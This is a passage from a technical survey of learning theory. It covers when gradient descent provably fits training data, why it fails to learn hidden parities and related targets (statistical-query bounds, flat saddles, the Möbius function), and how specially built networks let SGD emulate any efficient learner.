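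m ≥ poly(n, L, 1/δ)

and the step size η is of order δ / (poly(n, L) × m), then gradient descent brings the squared loss on the training examples below ε within a number of steps of order

(poly(n, L) / δ²) × log(1/ε)

Here poly stands for a polynomial, possibly a different one each time. The probability of failure over the random initialisation is at most e^(−c log² m) for some constant c > 0, so it approaches zero as the width grows. The required width and the step size both grow in proportion to the number of outputs. Similar guarantees hold for SGD, classification losses, convolutional networks and networks with shortcut connections.

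The proof shows that near a random start, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times δm/n² times the loss. The gradient therefore cannot vanish while the loss is above zero, so this neighbourhood contains no spurious minima or saddles. It also shows that a step of the right size lowers the loss by a fixed fraction. Repeated steps therefore shrink the loss exponentially, and it reaches almost zero before the weights leave the neighbourhood.

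Allen-Zhu, Li and Song did not try to keep the polynomials small, so the theorem requires networks far wider than those in use. It also cannot guarantee performance on new examples, because it holds for any labels, whether they come from a simple rule or from coin flips.

### The near-linear regime and its limits

The weights can stay near their starting values because there are so many of them. Each has to move only slightly for the combined effect on the output to be large. For such small moves, a linear approximation describes the network well:

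N(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ N(x; w₀) + Δ·g(x)

Here w₀ is the starting weights, Δ is the change in the weights from training, and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. The squared loss is then a convex function of Δ, as it is for a network with a single layer. Gradient descent changes the output at x by a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′) measures the similarity of two inputs using the untrained network's gradients. This similarity function, or kernel, is called the neural tangent kernel.

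In this regime, the network only learns how to weight the features in g(x), which the random start fixed. A network with p weights has p features, and their combinations fill at most p dimensions. There are 2ᵈ parity functions on d inputs, all perpendicular to one another, so p features can capture, on average, at most a fraction p/2ᵈ of a parity function's squared size. For d = 100 and a trillion weights, this is less than 10⁻¹⁸. No setting of Δ would then do noticeably better on a typical parity than always outputting 0, although an ordinary ReLU network with 101 units can compute parity exactly.

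Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. A kernel method's answer is a sum with one term per training example, so evaluating it takes about as much work as learning it. A kernel method therefore cannot find a function that is quick to evaluate but infeasible to learn, such as a hidden parity.

Parity also shows that the convergence theorem guarantees a fit to the training examples but not accurate predictions on new inputs. Two different lists of +1s and −1s, scaled to length 1, are at least 2/√d apart, so a network of polynomial width can meet the theorem's conditions. Gradient descent will then fit any polynomial number of parity examples in polynomial time, but for nearly every S, a network that stays in the near-linear regime will still be useless on new inputs.

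Real networks often leave this regime. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song acknowledge that weights tend to move further in practice than their theory allows. In their measurements on image classifiers, the gradient stayed large and still gave a direction that lowered the loss. The limits of kernels therefore apply to this method of proof, but may not apply to a network whose features change during training.

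### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues had already shown in experiments that ordinary networks can fit data with nothing in it to learn. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as before. The results without weight decay or altered copies of the images were:

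| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would get 10% of the labels right. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Networks also achieved a perfect fit when random noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any adjustment of its training settings.

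Standard methods of discouraging memorisation mostly failed, though one network did not fit the random labels when its training penalised large weights. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a puzzle for learning theory. If the networks could express only simple rules, they would have had high training error on random labels. They can evidently express almost any labelling of the training set, so limited capacity cannot explain why they do well on true labels.

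The second reading of the general claim, that training finds weights which fit the examples, therefore holds for wide networks when the inputs are distinct. Proofs cover extremely wide networks, and experiments show the same result at ordinary widths. But a network can fit the examples by memorising them, without learning a rule.

### Tree tensor networks

None of this explains why gradient descent cannot learn some rules. Bad local minima might still be the cause, because the models proven to have none either cannot express such rules at all (deep linear networks) or cannot express them at a feasible size (kernels). Furman and colleagues therefore analysed a model that can express these rules but is simple enough for exact proofs.

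The model is a tree tensor network, in which each node receives a list of numbers from each of its children, combines them and passes a new list to its parent. The combination must be multilinear, meaning it is linear in each incoming list when the others stay fixed, as the product xy is linear in x and in y separately. The trainable weights are the coefficients of these combinations. If every node has only one child, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

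Such a tree can carry out logic. Represent the bit 0 by the list (1, 0) and the bit 1 by (0, 1). If a node receives (u₀, u₁) and (v₀, v₁), it computes AND by outputting

(u₀v₀ + u₀v₁ + u₁v₀, u₁v₁)

For the bits 1 and 0, the lists are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output is (1, 0), which represents 0. In general, the node has a weight for every combination of two input bits and one output bit. The weight is 1 if the gate gives that output for those inputs, and 0 otherwise. We can connect nodes in the same pattern as the gates to build any Boolean formula in which each variable appears at most once. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) takes three nodes.

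Parity is also such a formula. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1, and a tree of d − 1 XOR nodes computes the parity of d bits. Nodes can also ignore inputs, so the model contains the parity function of every set S. Gradient descent cannot learn this whole family in polynomially many steps, so hidden parity is as hard for tree tensor networks as for ordinary networks.

### Why the trees have no bad minima of a certain kind

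Despite this, Furman and colleagues proved that every minimum-norm local minimum is global, for every target the tree can represent. A setting of the weights has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. For example, if two weights in a chain have product 4, a = b = 2 has minimum norm because its sum of squares is 8, while a = 1, b = 4 has a sum of 17.

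To see why the theorem is true, suppose training has stopped at a minimum-norm point with a loss above zero. Furman and colleagues proved that some connection in the tree must then carry lists with fewer independent directions than it has room for. The weights for an unused direction must be zero at both ends of the connection, because otherwise we could set them to zero and get the same function with a smaller norm.

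Now take a connected group of N nodes joined by such connections, and change all of them at once. To each node, add t times a new term that sends and receives signals only along the unused directions. If we changed only some of the nodes, a new signal would sooner or later meet an unchanged neighbour, whose weight for that direction is zero, and it would have no effect. When all N nodes change, the signal gets through, and the output changes by tᴺU, where U is a pattern we can choose. If R is the current error (the output minus the target), the squared loss changes by

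tᴺ⟨R, U⟩ + ½t²ᴺ‖U‖²

The inner product ⟨R, U⟩ measures how closely U aligns with the error. We can choose U so that this inner product is negative. For small enough t, the first term then outweighs the second and the loss falls, so the point is not a local minimum.

The minimum-norm condition is a fairly natural one. If training starts at minimum norm and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the weights stay at minimum norm. In the two-weight chain, this is because a² − b² never changes. A penalty on large weights pulls training towards minimum norm from any start, at an exponential rate. An ordinary random start does not satisfy the condition exactly, but one with very small weights comes close.

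The theorem also requires that the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, that the tree can represent the target exactly, and that the connections do not form loops. Spurious minima can appear when the loss is different, when the target is not representable or when the network is a ring. They can also appear away from minimum norm, as in a three-input example constructed by Furman and colleagues. Away from minimum norm, a weaker result still holds. From any non-optimal point, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, but it may first have to cross a long flat stretch. The researchers also used AI models to write machine-checked proofs of the two main theorems, which exposed one overlooked case, a target that is zero everywhere.

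### How flat a saddle point can be

The escape route in the proof also suggests why training could be slow. The loss falls only in proportion to tᴺ, so if many nodes have to change together, small changes barely reduce it.

Parity of all d inputs is one example. If every weight in the tree is ½, the output is (½, ½) for every input, an even split between the two answers. Furman and colleagues proved that this point is a saddle of order at least d/2 when d is a power of two and at least 4. Moving the weights a small distance r from this point can therefore lower the loss by at most C × r^(d/2 + 1), where C does not depend on r.

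The exponent comes from counting nodes. The part of the target still missing changes sign whenever any input bit flips. A node with equal weights adds up its inputs and cancels any such change of sign. For the missing part to reach the output, all d/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree and the node at the top have to change, so the improvement is a product of at least d/2 + 1 small changes. Furman and colleagues suspect that the true order is d − 2, which agrees with their numerical checks for d = 4 and d = 8.

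A loss with one variable gives a sense of how flat this is. Let the loss near the saddle be −sᵏ, where s > 0 is the distance already travelled. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent moves at speed k × sᵏ⁻¹. For k > 2, getting from s₀ to 1 takes a time of

(s₀^(−(k − 2)) − 1) / (k(k − 2))

Starting from s₀ = 0.1, gradient descent escapes an ordinary saddle, with k = 2, in a time of about 1.2, and a saddle with k = 3 in a time of 3. When d = 100, k = d/2 + 1 = 51, and the escape time is about 4 × 10⁴⁵. A minimum-norm path leads out of this saddle without ever going uphill, but plain gradient descent would take too long to follow it to be practical.

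At s = 0.1, the slope is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so an adaptive optimiser that estimated it from a batch of examples would mostly amplify sampling noise.

Furman and colleagues suggest that flat saddles of this kind make hard targets hard to learn, but they have not proved it. Their calculation concerns one saddle, and they do not show that training from a random start comes near it. They also point out that when gradients are noisy, a flat saddle may slow training only if training is unlikely to find the way out by chance. Finally, the saddle occurs when the target is the parity of all the inputs, which is a single known function. The proof of hardness instead concerns the whole family of parities, with S unknown, and does not use the shape of the loss.

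## Why does gradient descent fail to learn a hidden parity?

Ordinary training fails on hidden parity with only about 30 inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put each of the d inputs into S with probability one half, then trained a network to predict the parity of the inputs in S from random examples. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, several times more than it needs to represent any of these parities. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yN(x)), which is zero when the output N(x) has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1.

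Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the number of inputs, d, increased. At about d = 30, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. Thirty inputs is very few, since even a small photograph has thousands. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' explanation for the failure applies to every differentiable network, whereas the experiment alone could not rule out that this network was badly designed or needed more time.

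### Different parities are uncorrelated

The parities x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, for example, are uncorrelated. Their product is x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1. Over all inputs, x₁x₃ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages to zero.

The same happens with any two different sets S and T. The inputs in both sets cancel, so the product of their parities is the parity of the inputs in exactly one set. At least one such input exists, and flipping it changes the product's sign, so the product averages to zero.

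So if S has 15 members and a network computes the parity of 14 of them, it labels exactly half of all inputs correctly, which is no better than a coin flip. Because every wrong guess at S is equally bad, a learner cannot find S by improving a rough guess.

### The gradient is almost the same for every target

Let h be the target function and let the loss be ½(N(x) − h(x))². Write g(x) for the gradient of the network's output with respect to its current weights, and E for the average over all inputs. The population gradient of the loss is

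E[N(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)]

Only the second term depends on the target. Its entry for weight j is the correlation between h and gⱼ, where gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the output changes with weight j.

These correlations cannot be large for many parities at once. There are 2ᵈ parities, all uncorrelated and all with an average square of 1, so they act as perpendicular axes for functions on the inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of gⱼ's correlations with all the parities add up to the average square of gⱼ. The typical squared correlation is therefore only 1/2ᵈ of that total. Adding up over all the weights gives

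average over S of ‖E[h(x)g(x)]‖² ≤ G²/2ᵈ

where G² is the average squared length of g(x). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the bound for any family H of uncorrelated functions whose average squares are at most 1. If h is a random member of H, the variance of the gradient is at most G²/|H|, where |H| is the number of functions in the family.

The bound depends on the architecture only through G. It holds for any weights chosen without knowledge of S, so a better random initialisation does not avoid it. It also extends to the hinge loss and other classification losses whose slope is at most 1. Because the label is always +1 or −1, the gradient of such a loss is the sum of a term that does not depend on the label and a term multiplied by the label, and the same argument applies to the second term.

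The bound is an average over targets, so the gradient may still differ noticeably for a few parities. There are only 435 pairs among 30 inputs, so the bound for parities of two inputs is much weaker, at G²/435, and gradient descent can find small sets. But a random S contains about half of the inputs.

For d = 30, the square root of 2³⁰ is 32,768, so the part of the gradient that depends on S typically has a length of at most about 0.00003G. Training has to detect this signal in a gradient estimated from a sample. Each example contributes a vector with a length of order G, so averaging b examples leaves random noise of order G/√b. The noise shrinks to the size of the signal only when b is about 2³⁰, which means about a billion examples for a single step. There are only 2³⁰ possible inputs, so a random sample of that size would include most of them, and the learner could store their labels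 in a lookup table instead.

### Gaussian elimination needs about d examples

The examples themselves contain plenty of information about S. Suppose there are three inputs and the hidden set is {1, 3}, so the label is x₁x₃. The learner sees three examples:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Let s₁ be 1 if input 1 belongs to S and 0 if it does not, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. The label is −1 when an odd number of the inputs in S are −1. Each example therefore gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

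- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the top equation to the bottom one cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the top one gives s₁ = 1, which recovers S = {1, 3}.

This is Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving linear equations. For d inputs, it takes about d³ steps and needs only slightly more than d examples. A wrong set agrees with each random example with probability one half, so it agrees with all n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are 2ᵈ − 1 wrong sets, so with n = d + 10 examples, the chance that any of them agrees with every example is below one in a thousand.

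| Inputs | Typical signal in the gradient, at most | Examples per step to average away the noise | Examples for Gaussian elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03G | 1,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.001G | 1 million | 30 |
| 30 | 0.00003G | 1 billion | 40 |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶G | 10³⁰ | 110 |

A network with few units can represent a hidden parity, and a short program can learn one in a fraction of a second. So neither the size of the network nor a shortage of data explains why gradient descent fails.

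### Statistical queries

Elimination combines individual examples exactly, whereas the population gradient contains only averages over them. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this difference into a general theory. A statistical query algorithm submits a yes-or-no property of a labelled example, such as "x₁ equals x₂ and the label is −1", together with a tolerance τ. It receives the fraction of examples that have the property, with an error of up to τ, but never sees the examples themselves. The algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, can check each property in polynomial time, and never needs a tolerance smaller than one over a polynomial.

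Kearns wanted algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. He proved that any family of functions that can be learned efficiently with statistical queries can also be learned efficiently when fewer than half of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Statistical queries can learn nearly every family then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parity. Learning parity by elimination is sensitive to noise because one wrong label produces a false equation, which can make the whole solution wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the best-known method for learning parity from noisy labels takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time.

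Kearns then proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn the parities at all. Consider any property and a parity chosen at random. The label of any particular input is equally likely to be +1 or −1 (except for the input made up only of +1s, whose label is always +1), and the labels of two different inputs are independent. The fraction of examples with the property therefore varies from target to target no more than the average of 2ᵈ fair coin flips would. One such flip has a variance of ¼, so the variance of the fraction is at most

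¼ × 1/2ᵈ = 1/2^(d+2)

Suppose that d = 100 and τ = 0.001, and that the algorithm always receives the average answer over all the parities. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, this average is within the tolerance of the correct answer for all but about a 2 × 10⁻²⁵ fraction of the parities. Each query rules out almost none of them, so the algorithm would need on the order of 10²⁴ queries to narrow down the choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

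Unlike the NP-hardness results for fitting small networks, this theorem does not depend on the unproven assumption that P differs from NP. It also holds however much computation the learner does between queries, because the answers do not contain the information needed to identify the parity.

Gradient descent on the population loss is a statistical query algorithm. Each entry of the gradient is an average, over examples, of a number calculated from x and y, so the algorithm can obtain it with one query. (The answers are then averages of numbers instead of fractions, but the difference isn't important.) Training a million weights for a million steps takes 10¹² queries, far fewer than 10²⁴. A tolerance of 0.001 is also realistic, since averaging over a million examples gives an error of about that size.

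The same argument covers full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, as long as rounding is coarse relative to the number of examples. Otherwise, the exact average over a finite training set could reveal details of individual examples.

### A treasure hunt, and where the comparison fails

One popular explanation compares training to a treasure hunt. After every move, the hunter's device reports whether the treasure is closer or farther away. The report is genuine with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise a coin flip. Detecting such a small bias would take about 2²⁰⁰ reports, so the device is worthless in practice. Hidden parity with 200 inputs has about the same signal-to-noise ratio.

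The comparison describes the population gradient well and shows why a cleverer architecture doesn't help. However, people sometimes conclude more from it than the theorem proves, namely that SGD cannot learn parities with any batch size or any starting weights. The false reports in the story contain no information, whereas the noise in SGD is the difference between the gradient on a few examples and the average gradient, so it depends on those examples and their labels. With a batch of one and squared loss, the update is computed from (N(x) − y)g(x) for a single example. A network whose starting weights were arranged to record x and y from such updates could then carry out elimination.

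Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this is possible. They clip each entry of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1 and round it to roughly the nearest multiple of ρ. For polynomially many weights and steps, their results depend on the batch size b:

- If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², SGD can learn nothing that statistical queries cannot, so it fails on parities.
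- If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitably built network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.
- Between these two sizes, the answer is not fully known.

With ρ = 0.001, the lower bound covers batches well above a few million examples and does not cover batches below 125. With ρ = 10⁻⁷, roughly the precision of standard 32-bit arithmetic, it does not cover batches of up to about a million. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to most practical training. Furman and colleagues give the same warning when they apply Kearns's result to gradient descent.

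The networks that escape this failure are special constructions, like the one *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) uses to show that SGD can learn parities. For more ordinary training, Abbe and Sandon (2018) proved a negative result in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that covers small batches. If the starting weights and the updates contain enough random noise, SGD on a random parity ends with weights that are hard to tell apart from those produced by training on random labels. The failure at 30 inputs is consistent with this result, because the network did not use the information in individual examples even though practical batches contain far fewer than a billion of them.

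The failure also depends on S being unknown. If a single parity were fixed in advance, somebody could choose the architecture or the starting weights to suit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the inputs.

### Periodic functions

The same problem occurs with smooth functions and smoothly distributed inputs, so it does not depend on parity's inputs and output taking only two values. Parity is also less unusual than it seems, because it is a linear function of the inputs followed by a periodic one. If bᵢ is 1 when input i is −1 and 0 otherwise, the parity of S is cos(πt), where t is the sum of bᵢ over the inputs in S.

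*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies targets of this type on continuous inputs, such as cos(2πv·x), where v is a hidden vector and the entries of x are independent and normally distributed. If two vectors v and v′ are a distance of 1 apart, and v and −v′ are at least as far apart, the average product of their cosines is only about 10⁻⁹. A moderately long v can therefore point in a great many directions that give nearly, though not exactly, uncorrelated targets.

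Shamir proved that, for a periodic function with values between −1 and 1 and a hidden vector of length 2r in a random direction, the variance of the gradient is at most of the order of

G² × e^(−c·min(d, r²))

for normally distributed inputs and mixtures of such distributions, where c is a positive constant. Similar bounds hold for other smooth input distributions. As with parity, the network can have any differentiable architecture. If the periodic function is continuous and made of straight pieces, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent the target exactly on any bounded region.

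A further theorem by Shamir covers the whole run of training. Suppose each gradient may contain an error of up to ε, the cube root of the variance bound. Then some choice of errors makes the algorithm return, with high probability, an output that does not depend on v, unless it takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For moderately large d and r, ε is smaller than ordinary rounding error. The theorem assumes the worst errors, and real rounding errors are not chosen to be harmful, but a signal this small is unlikely to survive rounding.

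The cosine target also shows that learning can be hard even without bad local minima. If the model is cos(2πw·x), with trainable weights w, the squared loss has zero gradient at only three points: a maximum at w = 0 and two global minima at v and −v, which give the same function. Almost everywhere else the loss is extremely flat. If v has length 2.8 and d is large, a random start of the same length will be about 4 away from both minima, and the gradient there will be about 10⁻¹³⁵ in size.

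### Small networks as targets

Periodic targets need many oscillations to be hard to learn. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) showed in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that some small, ordinary networks are no easier to learn. Their target networks have n normally distributed inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU or sigmoid units, and the labels are exactly the target's outputs.

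The construction hides a smooth version of parity inside the network. Choose a set S of k inputs, where 2ᵏ = m, and give the network one hidden unit for every pattern of k signs. Each unit adds up the inputs in S with its own pattern of signs and divides by √k. Its output weight is +1 if the pattern has an even number of minus signs and −1 if it has an odd number. With ReLU units and S = {1, 2}, the four units together compute

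(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

which is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ.

Flipping the sign of any input in S reverses the sign of the output. For two different sets of the same size, some input belongs to only one of them. Flipping that input reverses one function and leaves the other unchanged, so the product of the two functions averages to zero. With n = 1,000 inputs and m = 1,024 hidden units, k is 10, and there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets.

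Goel and colleagues prove two lower bounds. With real-valued labels, a learner that can only measure correlations between the label and functions of x needs at least n^(c·log m) queries for some constant c > 0, unless its tolerance is below about 1/n^(c′·log m) for some constant c′ > 0. This bound covers gradient descent with squared or logistic loss on any network of polynomial size. When the hidden network sets the probability that the label is +1, a bound of the same form applies to learners that can make any statistical query, even if they only have to do slightly better than guessing.

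When labels are real-valued, some large families of uncorrelated polynomials are hard to learn from correlations alone but easy to learn with other statistical queries. A lack of correlation between the possible targets therefore does not make them hard for every method.

These bounds grow faster than any polynomial when m grows with n, but slower than an exponential. Diakonikolas and others independently proved stronger bounds, exponential in the number of hidden units. Neither result means that most small networks are hard to imitate. Gradient descent provably succeeds when, for example, the hidden units' weight vectors are close enough to perpendicular and the output weights are positive. Such proofs need extra assumptions to rule out the hard networks.

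Goel and colleagues also explain why their theorem does not cover SGD on individual examples. With a specially built network, SGD can simulate any polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional proof that SGD fails on these targets would also prove that P differs from NP.

### The Möbius function

All of these results concern a target drawn from a large family. *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, April 2026) proves a similar result for a single function from number theory. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

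Pozdnyakov considers a network that receives an integer n either as its remainders after division by d different primes or as its d digits in a fixed prime base. Each remainder or digit becomes a point on a circle. The network is fully connected, can have any width and depth, and starts with weights drawn from a normal distribution. Training uses gradient descent with clipped gradients and added noise. The number of steps, the clipping limit and the inverse of the noise level can grow at most polynomially in d.

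Under these conditions, the theorem limits the probability that the trained network beats the constant answer 0 by more than d⁻ᶜ in mean squared error, for any fixed c > 0. With remainders as inputs, this probability falls faster than any fixed power of 1/d. With digits, it is below e^(−A·d^(1/10)) for some constant A > 0. Both bounds hold only for large enough d, and the theorem gives no explicit threshold.

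There is only one target, so the proof uses symmetry to create a family of targets. Rotating the points on the circles turns μ(n) into a shifted copy of itself. For example, when n is represented by its remainders, the copies are μ(n + a) for different shifts a. A fully connected network with normally distributed starting weights treats all these rotations alike, so it can learn μ only if it can learn the copies equally well. The proof then shows that no fixed function correlates well with many of these copies. For remainders, this follows from a theorem that Harold Davenport proved in 1937. For digits in odd bases, Pozdnyakov had to extend earlier work on binary numbers.

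The bounds become stronger if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the functions involved here. The proof was found with the help of the AI model Claude. IANS (2026) reported that the work had passed several important computer checks.

The result agrees with experiments by David Lowry-Duda, in which transformers (the type of network behind language models) learned something about whether μ(n) is zero but struggled to predict μ(n) itself better than by guessing. The result is weaker evidence against the general claim than parity is, because nobody knows a fast way to compute μ for large numbers, so other efficient methods may fail too. Pozdnyakov also proved that noisy gradient descent needs exponentially many steps or exponentially precise gradients to learn a random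 function with values +1 and −1 that satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n). Unlike the earlier proof, this one does not rely on symmetry.

The single-function theorem does not cover every realistic way of training a network on μ. It might not apply to a different encoding of n, a network that treats rotated inputs differently, or another training algorithm. A transformer that learns its own representation of the digits and trains with SGD satisfies none of the theorem's assumptions. Pozdnyakov expects such a transformer to fail too, but has no proof.

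## Can gradient descent learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn?

The negative results on hidden parity do not apply to SGD when a specially built network records individual examples in its weights. Abbe and Sandon used this to prove that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including hidden parities. The proof works because the network's starting weights already contain a learning algorithm.

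### The universality theorem

Abbe and Sandon proved the theorem for families of functions, such as the parities. Suppose the target is a random member of a family, and some polynomial-time algorithm can use polynomially many labelled examples to label new inputs with accuracy α. Then some polynomial-size network, trained by SGD on one example at a time for polynomially many steps, reaches an accuracy that approaches α as d grows. A computer can construct this network and its starting weights in polynomial time, without access to the target or the data.

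This does not contradict the NP-hardness of finding the best-fitting network, because SGD only has to match an efficient learner on tasks where one exists. It does not have to find the best fit to arbitrary labels.

The starting weights do not depend on the target, so for parities the same start works for every hidden set S. But the designer sets each weight deliberately rather than at random, so SGD's success from this start does not show that it would succeed from a random one.

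### A circuit that training leaves alone

The network consists of a circuit that carries out the steps of the learning algorithm and a memory that holds the algorithm's data. SGD must change the memory without changing the circuit. The longer version of the paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, achieves this with an unusual activation function f. It equals z³ when z is between −1 and 1, 2 when z is above 3/2, and −2 when z is below −3/2, with smooth joins between the pieces. Its slope is zero on the two constant pieces.

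Let 2 stand for true and −2 for false. Single units can then act as logic gates:

- NOT u = f(−u)
- u AND v = f(u + v − 2)
- u OR v = f(u + v + 2)

For AND, the sum inside f is 2 if both inputs are true, −2 if only one is, and −6 if neither is, so the unit outputs 2 only when both are true. In all three gates, the sum has an absolute value of at least 2, where f is flat. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope of f, so every weight in the circuit has zero gradient and stays the same throughout training. Flat activations stall ordinary training, but here they keep training from changing the program. A circuit of polynomial size can carry out each step of any polynomial-time algorithm, so the whole network can also be of polynomial size.

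### A memory that SGD writes

The sign of a weight stores one bit of memory. This weight is the first in a chain of six that leads to the network's output, and the circuit can open or close the chain. While the chain is closed, the gradient for its weights is zero. When the chain is open and the network outputs the wrong label, one SGD step reverses the sign of every weight in the chain.

To reverse the signs exactly, the step has to subtract 2w from each weight w. The units in the chain cube their inputs, so the chain contributes to the output a constant times

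w₁²⁴³ × w₂⁸¹ × w₃²⁷ × w₄⁹ × w₅³ × w₆

The derivative of this product with respect to a weight is the product times the weight's exponent, divided by the weight. If the square of each weight is proportional to the weight's exponent, the gradient is the same multiple of w for every weight w in the chain. A single step size then turns each w into w − 2w = −w, an overshoot that would be a mistake in ordinary training.

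If the network outputs the correct label, the loss and the gradient are zero, so the network cannot store anything from that example. Supplying random bits with each input solves this by letting the network output a random label during the learning phase. The network is then wrong on half of the examples, whatever they are, and can store information from those. This roughly doubles the number of examples the original algorithm needs. Once the network has stored enough, it stops writing to memory and outputs its actual predictions.

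For hidden parity with d = 100, the memory has room for 100 labelled examples, which take 10,100 bits, plus a small counter. The circuit checks whether each new input is a bitwise sum, modulo 2, of inputs already in memory. If so, the sum of their labels, also modulo 2, is the correct label. If not, the network outputs a random label and stores the example if that label is wrong. After about 200 examples, the memory holds enough inputs to form all the others as sums, and the network labels every input correctly.

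Learning a parity this way takes a larger network than representing it does. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that learning parities takes either memory that grows as d² or exponentially many examples, and Abbe and Sandon use this result to derive a minimum network size. When SGD trains on fresh examples, the weights are its only memory. A network with far fewer than d²/log d weights of ordinary precision therefore cannot learn hidden parity in polynomial time, although a number of weights proportional to d is enough to represent it.

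### One start for many tasks

The parity network contains an algorithm for only one family of tasks, but Abbe and Sandon also describe a single initialisation that works for every task learnable within a fixed budget of dᶜ examples and dᶜ steps per example. Its circuit trains every program of up to log log d bits on the data, tests the results on new examples and keeps the most accurate one. This takes polynomial time because there are only about log d such programs, and any given program is included once d is large enough.

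"Large enough" is an extreme condition. A program of 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, is on the list only when d exceeds 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Even if the list included all programs of up to log d bits, which would still take polynomial time, a 100-bit program would require 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit and has almost no bearing on networks anybody could build.

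The memory is impractical too. Each chain repeatedly cubes a small number and contributes so little to the output that at least 10⁷⁹ chains must act together to produce a 1 or −1. A gentler activation function would reduce this number to about 1,000. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* describes the choices of network and training settings as "in many ways unreasonable" and notes that running the learning algorithm directly would be much more efficient.

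The result does not depend on infinitely precise arithmetic, however. A second version still works if every weight shifts at every step by up to 1/(d²t), where t is the number of examples. For d = 100 and t = 1,000, that is 10⁻⁷. This version writes each bit only once and uses an activation function that is also flat near zero, so that small errors do not build up. (The earlier proof that noisy SGD fails on parities assumes more noise than this.)

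Theorists therefore cannot prove that SGD fails on an efficiently learnable task without restricting the network, its starting weights or the training procedure.

### Why large batches break the construction

With a large batch, each update averages over many examples, and the details that the memory needs cancel out. Abbe and Sandon measure how far this goes using the cross-predictability of a family, which is the average squared correlation between two members chosen at random. For the family of all parities it is 1/2ᵈ. If training uses batches of b fresh examples and adds random noise of size σ to each update, they prove that

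error ≥ ½ − (J/σ) × (1/b + CP)^(1/4)

Here CP is the cross-predictability, and J is the sum of the typical gradient lengths over a training run with all labels random. Random guessing gives an error of ½.

Suppose J/σ is 100 and CP is negligible. With b = 1, the right-hand side is far below zero, so the bound is consistent with the universality theorem. With b = 10¹², the last factor is 0.001 and the error is at least 0.4. For parities, a sharper version of the bound replaces the power ¼ with ½, so a batch of about a million gives the same minimum error.

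For a random parity of k inputs, the cross-predictability is one divided by the number of possible sets of k inputs. Noisy gradient descent with exact averages and polynomial resources can learn these parities only if k stays fixed as d grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that such limits apply most directly to noisy gradient descent on the population loss. Extending them to another training method requires showing that approximate averages are enough to reproduce its updates.

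### How batch size and precision interact

Large batches prevent SGD from isolating individual examples only if the gradients are also imprecise. When gradients are rounded to multiples of ρ, SGD can still imitate any learner if the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ). Abbe and colleagues prove this by showing how to recover a single example from a batch. Much larger batches limit SGD to statistical queries.

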